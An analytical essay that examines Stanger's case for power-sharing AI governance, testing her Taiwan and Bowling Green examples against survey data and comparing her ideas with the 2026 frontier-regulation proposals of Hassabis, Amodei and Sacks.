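Stanger says that the practices she wants "already run at state scale in Taiwan." Her main example is an online assembly on 23 March 2024, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned as a deliberative poll. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a survey, discusses the subject with the help of briefing papers and experts, and then answers the survey again. The agenda included questions about how platforms should deal with false information and forged media in general, according to *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, although Stanger describes the assembly as being about deepfake investment scams.

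The organizers texted 200,000 random phone numbers and got 1,760 valid replies, less than 1 percent. They chose participants from the respondents to match the population by age, sex and region, and 447 attended. Stanger calls them demographically representative, which is true of those three traits. But about 88 percent had a college or graduate degree, according to the ministry's account, *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. Almost 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organizers had aimed for about half.

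Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 points, as Stanger reports, but she leaves out that 55.6 percent still supported it afterwards. Deliberation evidently made people more cautious about disclosure. She is also accurate in saying that "nearly nine in 10" wanted platforms to detect and label AI content. The figure was 88.4 percent, down from 92.8 percent before the discussion.

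About 85 percent of participants also agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for the integrity of information, and about 86 percent agreed that the government should. At least seven in ten must have agreed with both, which the survey allowed, but someone drafting a law would have to choose between platforms and the government.

After the assembly, Taiwan passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. It came into force on 31 July 2024, and the ministry then designated four foreign advertising platforms that had to comply, according to *Taiwan*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Advertisers must disclose deepfakes, and platforms must verify who is paying for an advertisement, as the legal publisher Chambers explains. These rules are narrower than what the assembly supported, which was labels on posts of every kind.

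It is less clear that the assembly caused the law, since the government might have passed much the same one without it. In a notice, *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*, the ministry called the public's views "important references" for policy. It later wrote that those views would "correspond to" a bill the cabinet had recently proposed. Taiwanese people were also fed up with fraud. The cabinet approved the drafts in May and the legislature passed them within two months, which the Taipei Times (2024) took as a sign of both consensus and public dissatisfaction.

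Tang goes further, saying that the assembly's proposals became law and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent through 2025, according to official figures. *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* (2026) reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, but Meta's count doesn't show whether scams fell, because removals would rise with better policing and also with more fraud. If Tang is right, Taiwan has found a good way to regulate advertisements, but it is still a government regulating companies, which is closer to the Roadmap than to a federation of libraries.

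### The trust figures

Stanger also cites Tang for the claim that only about 9 percent of Taiwanese trusted their government in 2014, and that over 70 percent did six years later. Tang has said this, but on another occasion described the figures instead as the approval ratings of two different presidents, 9 percent for Ma Ying-jeou and 70 percent for his successor, Tsai Ing-wen. Tang attributed Tsai's rating partly to help from g0v, a community of civic technologists, during the pandemic.

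The timing is also a problem. Tang has put trust at only 20 percent in 2018, so most of the increase would have come between then and 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Taiwan Insight's *Does the Public Still Trust the Tsai Administration?* (2022) cites a September 2020 survey in which 91 percent were satisfied with the government's handling of the pandemic, as were 79 percent of the main opposition party's supporters.

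Independent surveys of trust itself show a different pattern. *Taiwan's Sunflower Movement and the Older Generation* (Taiwan Empirical Survey Data Platform, 2025) summarizes the political scientist Min-Hua Huang's analysis of five rounds of the Asian Barometer Survey between 2001 and 2018. He found that about 75 percent of Taiwanese distrusted the government throughout, whichever party was in power. The data stop before 2020, so they can't rule out a later jump, but they show no sign of a steady recovery after 2014. Leaders' ratings can also fall quickly. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that trust in President Lai Ching-te dropped from 55.8 to 42.3 percent in a year. The 9-to-70 figure is therefore very weak evidence that Taiwan's civic technology worked, though the technology may have had benefits that a president's popularity doesn't measure.

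### Bowling Green

Stanger's American example is Bowling Green, Kentucky, the seat of Warren County. For a month in early 2025, the county used Pol.is to ask residents what the area should become over the next 25 years. People typed in ideas and voted to agree, disagree or pass on everyone else's. *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*, published in County News, reports 7,890 participants, 3,940 distinct ideas and over a million votes. Fewer than 200 people usually come to the county's public meetings.

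By that standard it was a great success, but the participants were only about 5 percent of the county's nearly 150,000 residents, and they selected themselves. Organizers went to soup kitchens, flea markets and the line at the motor vehicle office to find people who don't normally take part. Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that the site collected no demographic information, so nobody can say how well this worked. The average participant voted on around 130 ideas, about 3 percent of the total.

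Volunteers in eight groups then combined the results with their own proposals. A consulting firm, InnoEngine, condensed their reports into nine priorities, and the organizers presented these to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. Stanger writes in her essay that the county's population may double, but Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) projects 233,000 people by 2050, an increase of about 55 percent.

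Public opinion influenced the plan but did not determine it. Early in the exercise, residents broadly agreed on fixing traffic on Scottsville Road, replacing trees lost to storms, having fewer vape shops and improving the riverfront. The plan includes the riverfront, where the county has sped up work and is considering an amphitheater. But the first of the plan's nine priorities is a coordinated effort to tell the region's story, which seems more like a committee's idea than a resident's. In its *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026), the Warren County Planning Commission promises another round of public comment before a new comprehensive plan replaces the current one, by the end of 2027.

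The residents discussed roads and shops, not how to govern AI. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* describes how the county sorted their ideas with Sensemaker, a tool that runs on Google's Gemini model. To hear from its residents, the county relied on one of the firms whose power Stanger wants to reduce. It probably had good reason to, since Google estimates that the tool saved 28 days of work.

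### Consultation or control

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale of how much control the public has over decisions. At level 0, an authority decides alone. At level 1, it consults the public but is not bound by the answer. At level 2, the public's decision takes effect unless the authority vetoes or amends it by a set procedure, and at level 3 there is no veto. At level 4, a binding public process also starts automatically when a specified condition arises. At level 5, the public also controls when and how such processes happen.

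Taiwan's assembly and Bowling Green's online forum were both at level 1, because officials chose the question, received the answers and decided what to do with them. When the charter of Stanger's Kami ran out, the community would have to vote on whether to keep the Kami, and the vote would bind the operator. That is roughly level 4, provided the board represents the community. Her cases are good evidence that ordinary people will spend an afternoon discussing technology policy and that some change their minds when they do, but they don't show people controlling an AI system.

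Ovadya and colleagues describe a case that comes closer. For its Collective Constitutional AI project, the frontier lab Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI model to follow. It trained a research model on the results and later used one of the principles to train a model it released. This gave the public a slight influence on an AI system, but Anthropic decided how much.

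Stanger's essay offers even less evidence for federation and portability. She names no group of institutions that already runs AI systems over open protocols, and no user who has carried context from one provider to another. The closest thing to a prototype is the local AI system that Tang has fine-tuned on a laptop for three years to draft email. Tang says that anyone with 16 gigabytes of memory could do the same. This makes a Kami technically believable. But Tang doesn't have to satisfy a board or neighbors who want the system run differently, so the example can't show whether a hundred libraries would agree on common rules and keep to them.

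## How does this approach differ from safety-first and accelerationist views, and can it answer them?

Stanger's libraries would run small AI systems, but the hardest decisions of 2026 have concerned the largest ones. In April, Anthropic declined to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public and offered it to some 50 vetted partners. Stanger allows that this may have been the responsible course, but she objects that one private firm decided it alone, with no public deliberation and nobody to hold it to account. Safety-first advocates, who give priority to preventing catastrophic harm, have proposed ways to bring outsiders into such decisions. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible under few legal limits, would mostly leave these decisions to the company.

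### Two safety-first plans

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He thinks that AI with all the brain's cognitive abilities is probably only a few years away, and that commercial and geopolitical competition is pushing development ahead of anyone's understanding. He proposes an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organization that regulates stockbrokers under federal supervision. At first, labs would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous capabilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among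 the labs.

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would give the government more power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants the industry to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes his proposal. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and outside evaluators inside the labs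 would have roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, and even training or internal use, through a "well-defined administrative process." Amodei also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one, because he fears AI systems could start improving AI without human involvement.

Neither Hassabis's plan nor Amodei's would have determined who got Anthropic's model in April. The body Hassabis proposes would test models before release, but he doesn't specify whether a preview for 50 partners would count as a release. Under Amodei's plan, officials could have stopped the preview, but if they had no objection, Anthropic would still have chosen the partners.

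Some safety researchers share Stanger's fear of concentrated power and count it among the catastrophes to prevent. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, because the group would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. These researchers and Allen could agree on many safeguards. But someone who fears a coup may be content with strong checks on leaders, whereas Allen also wants ordinary people to share in governing even when there is no threat of a coup.

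### Sacks and the case for fewer rules

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March and now helps lead the president's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture." *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses that adapt many small models can't. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he had told both companies they were free to slow down, but objected to what they wanted in return. He accused them of seeking a waiver from antitrust law so they could form a cartel, and an approval process that would supersede product liability.

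Under Sacks's approach, Anthropic would have made the April decision much as it did, knowing that anyone harmed by a bad decision could sue. The threat of a lawsuit works well when a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it, but it works badly for a pandemic, which could cause more damage than any company could pay for.

Sacks's point about fixed costs is a fair warning about regulation in general, but it mostly doesn't apply to these two plans. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those of startups and universities, and Amodei's rules apply to frontier models. The costs would fall on new companies trying to reach the frontier, which would reduce competition, but much less than Sacks describes.

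Accelerationists also have a moral argument. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that a pause in AI that causes preventable deaths "is a form of murder" (Axios, *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, 2023). Amodei, who joined the field hoping to speed up medicine, expects the same benefits and still wants to slow down. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" to defend a slower pace on accelerationist grounds.

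Power-sharing liberalism has no easy reply to Andreessen, because deliberation takes time and sick people may die while they wait. Allen's theory implies that the people who bear both the dangers and the delays should decide how to balance them. But a patient who needs a drug next year may reasonably care more about what is decided than about who decides it.

### Present harms and existential risk

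The Roadmap responds to the safety-first view by arguing that nobody has to choose between the camp worried about extreme or even existential AI disasters and the camp worried about harms already happening, such as biased software and privacy violations. Allen and colleagues call the supposed trade-off "an organizational problem" rather than a fundamental philosophical one. Existing agencies would handle present harms, while a new agency or task force would watch for dangerous new capabilities.

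This is partly right. Some officials can investigate discrimination in hiring while others test whether a model can help make a pathogen, and both efforts would benefit from better-trained staff. People who worry about very different risks can also support the same audits.

But assigning the tasks to different agencies does not settle how to divide the money among them. Suppose Congress has another billion dollars to spend on AI oversight. It could reduce a harm that certainly affects thousands of people now, or a small chance of a disaster that would kill millions. To choose, legislators must answer philosophical questions about how much an unlikely catastrophe matters and perhaps about what they owe to future generations.

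Goals can also conflict. In April, Anthropic's restriction kept a powerful hacking tool away from most people who might misuse it, but it also prevented a small hospital outside the group of partners from using the model to find security holes in its own network. An agency responsible for dangerous capabilities might have approved, while one responsible for fair competition objected. Someone would have had to overrule one of them. Allen and her co-authors could reply that elected representatives should decide, which suits their theory. But that would make the dispute political, and the representatives would still need reasons for ranking one goal above the other.

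The Roadmap's impatience with talk of extinction goes back to "How AI Fails Us" (2022), a paper it refers readers to, which Allen wrote with Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu and others, but without Stanger. That paper called the pursuit of large autonomous systems unproductive as well as dangerous. It urged researchers to build tools that help people cooperate, with Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy as models.

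The word "unproductive" was wrong. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei observed that models which could hardly produce a usable line of code four years earlier now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies. The Roadmap's description of extreme risks as "far-out" has also become harder to defend. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. It is still unclear whether an extinction-level disaster is as unlikely as the Roadmap suggested, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability.

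The 2022 paper's political judgment has held up much better. The paper warned that this kind of AI would concentrate power and decision-making in an engineering elite, and the April decision is a good example. Rapid progress doesn't refute its advice to build tools for cooperation either, because a technology can work extremely well and still leave most people with less control over their lives.

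### Stanger against the standards body

Stanger calls Hassabis's proposal "light years better" than the government's improvised interventions of 2026, but she expects it to fail. She cites the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up in 2020 as a kind of supreme court for decisions about users' posts. The board eventually received more than $200 million. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking program and rewrote its speech rules without consulting or warning the board. Stanger concludes that a company can always limit or end the powers of a watchdog it created.

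The precedent fits the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, when a lab could withdraw as freely as Zuckerberg ignored his board, but it fits the later phase poorly. Facebook created the Oversight Board itself, whereas American law requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which a federal agency supervises. A lab that needed a passing result to sell its model could not change the rules on its own. Stanger's argument would be stronger if she focused on funding and board membership. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the funding, and the labs would help develop the first tests. He would give board seats to independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but mentions none for the public.

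In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a similar complaint about Amodei's September call for a slower pace. He doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei has since written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." Stanger's objection therefore applies less to Amodei's plan, which gives government the final power.

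Stanger also objects that the standards body would test models without changing who controls the larger system. A model could pass every test for deception and biological weapons while its users still had no say in its rules and no way to take their history elsewhere. She is right, but this is a reason to add portability and federation alongside testing, which is useful even when one company controls the system. A town would need both, since a testing body can't give it control of its archive and its libraries can't test a frontier model for dangerous biology.

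### The secret rules of June 2026

Stanger is harsher about the executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under it, labs voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to "covered frontier models." The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count. In early August, officials privately circulated the detailed rules to a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and do not intend to publish them. Stanger compares this with China, where the internet regulator reviews models and negotiates the real terms privately with a few national champions.

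Stanger overstates her case when she calls the arrangement "centralization in near-pure form," because a lab can refuse to take part. Keeping tests secret can also be sensible. Hassabis wants some tests that labs haven't seen, so they can't train a model to pass them, and a published test of knowledge about pathogens might help someone who wants to cause harm. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish the rules for deciding which models are "covered," the names of the models that qualified, and what happens when one does badly. Stanger's argument would be stronger if she distinguished secret questions from secret rules.

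The public had little part in the alternatives either. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a blueprint for federal law that a frontier developer published the day after the order. The blueprint would write several state AI laws into federal law and then bar the states from making their own. This would take power away from governments closer to the people who live under the rules.

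Stanger's tiering rule checks only users' identity and location. Taken literally, it would have opened Anthropic's model in April to far more people than the company did, including any criminal with valid identity documents. A driver's license, which Stanger uses as a comparison, also requires a test. Since she allows that Anthropic may have acted responsibly, she would presumably accept stricter conditions for the strongest hacking tools. Whoever wrote those conditions would then hold the real power. Under the Roadmap, the AI Regulatory Body would have written them. Stanger wants civil society to write the rules, but a federation of libraries cannot bind Anthropic without a law, and she names nobody to enforce one.

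### Is centralization a race America would lose?

People who want fewer limits on AI often warn that sharing power is too risky for the United States while it races China. Stanger argues that the race is a reason to share power. She holds that America can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralization, because an authoritarian state already concentrates power and faces no penalty for it at home. A democracy that centralizes is therefore competing where China has the advantage. She thinks it should instead choose a plural system, which China can't copy without losing political control.

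The premise about the frontier is sound for now. In *AI #197*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) treats American companies' large lead in closed models as an important protection against dangerous discoveries. But the United States doesn't have to beat China at centralization, because the two countries compete over what their AI can do, and centralization matters only if it helps make AI more capable. If it does, America could lose its lead by following Stanger's advice, and if it doesn't, the United States has no reason to fear being worse at it.

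Training frontier models does seem to require concentration, at least of money and machines. Stanger reports that one lab has committed $250 billion to future purchases from a single cloud provider, more than three times her highest estimate for the whole federation. The federation isn't meant to train frontier models, so America would have many bodies running small systems and a few companies building the large ones. That might be a good arrangement, but it would leave the firms she calls digital sovereigns in control of the race.

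China's open models are harder for her to explain. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Kahn noted in July, in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), that President Xi Jinping had signaled continued support for open AI. American firms already build on these models. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks cites Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, which both started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. China has thus spread a powerful technology around the world without giving its citizens a share in governing it.

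Stanger could fairly answer that releasing open weights does not make a political system plural, since the Chinese government still reviews what its people may use. But this defines plurality by who governs, and plurality in that sense no longer gives America an obvious advantage in the race. It is also awkward that a historical society looking for the best free model to adapt might well choose a Chinese one. Sacks would see no harm in this, because a downloaded model runs on its owner's machines and sends no data back to China.

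The argument from liberty is better than the one about winning. If Americans concentrate control over AI to defend a free society, they may make that society less free. This would hold even if centralization were the faster route.

### Models that anyone can download

Tiered access depends on an operator who can turn people away. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without showing anyone a license. Stanger herself says the new home-computer chip can run a model "approaching frontier capability." If an open model matched the one Anthropic withheld in April, limiting access to 50 partners would protect very little.

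Stanger does not answer this objection. She says only that a system this powerful can't be open to everyone, anonymous to everyone and safe for everyone at once. Her best reply would be to apply tiering before publication, by forbidding the open release of models with the most dangerous capabilities. The Roadmap also opposes unregulated open release. Hassabis would cover open frontier models from any country, but his main penalty is exclusion from the American market, and developers can release a free model without access to that market.

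A second reply, also not Stanger's, is that even a temporary delay is useful. While a dangerous capability exists only in closed models, software makers can use it to find and repair weaknesses. Governments could also check identity at a later stage by requiring companies that make DNA to order to verify their customers. This would help against homemade pathogens but not against cyberattacks, for which a criminal needs only the model and a computer. Tiering can therefore slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it can't be the main defense for long.

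### Slow deliberation and dangerous secrets

Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Stanger also complains that legislatures are slow, so she has to address the same objection to citizens' assemblies. Taiwan's fraud law took effect about four months after the citizens' assembly, which is very quick for lawmaking but about four times as long as the 30 days of testing that Hassabis proposes. Anthropic now waits only 14 days before letting a new model do research on its successors.

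Stanger's reply is to prepare early. She points out that diplomats and scientists built restraints on chemical and nuclear weapons in the periods between catastrophes, from the Geneva Protocol of 1925 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. She adds that a small circle of experts could sustain nuclear restraint, but almost everyone has access to AI, so the public has to learn the habits of restraint too. This history suggests that preparation can work, but those restraints took decades to build.

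A more practical answer, which she doesn't give, is to separate making rules from applying them. An assembly could have debated in 2025 who should get access to a model that was very good at hacking, and how to choose among applicants. Officials could then have applied its rules within days in April and published their reasons. The weakness is that AI models keep gaining capabilities nobody planned for. Officials would need discretion to handle these, and citizens would need a way to review their decisions afterwards.

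Some discoveries also become more dangerous when people discuss them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack newer encryption standards. The attack required impractical amounts of computing power, but worried cryptographers set up an emergency review group. Mowshowitz reported that by 3 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and six other companies had joined the US government in urging a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A lab that found a practical way to break the encryption banks and hospitals use now would have a good reason to tell the government first and keep the method secret, since an open debate about which algorithms were weak would give attackers a place to start.

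Stanger does not consider such a case in her essay. She accepts limits on access to dangerous capabilities through tiering, so she could accept limits on dangerous findings as well. Her best reply is that people can govern a secret without knowing what it is. They could decide in advance whom a lab must tell, how long it may stay silent and who will later judge whether the silence was justified. The reviewers would need to see the finding and be independent of both the lab and the government. Independence from the government matters because the NSA protects American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so it may benefit from a weakness that everyone else needs repaired.
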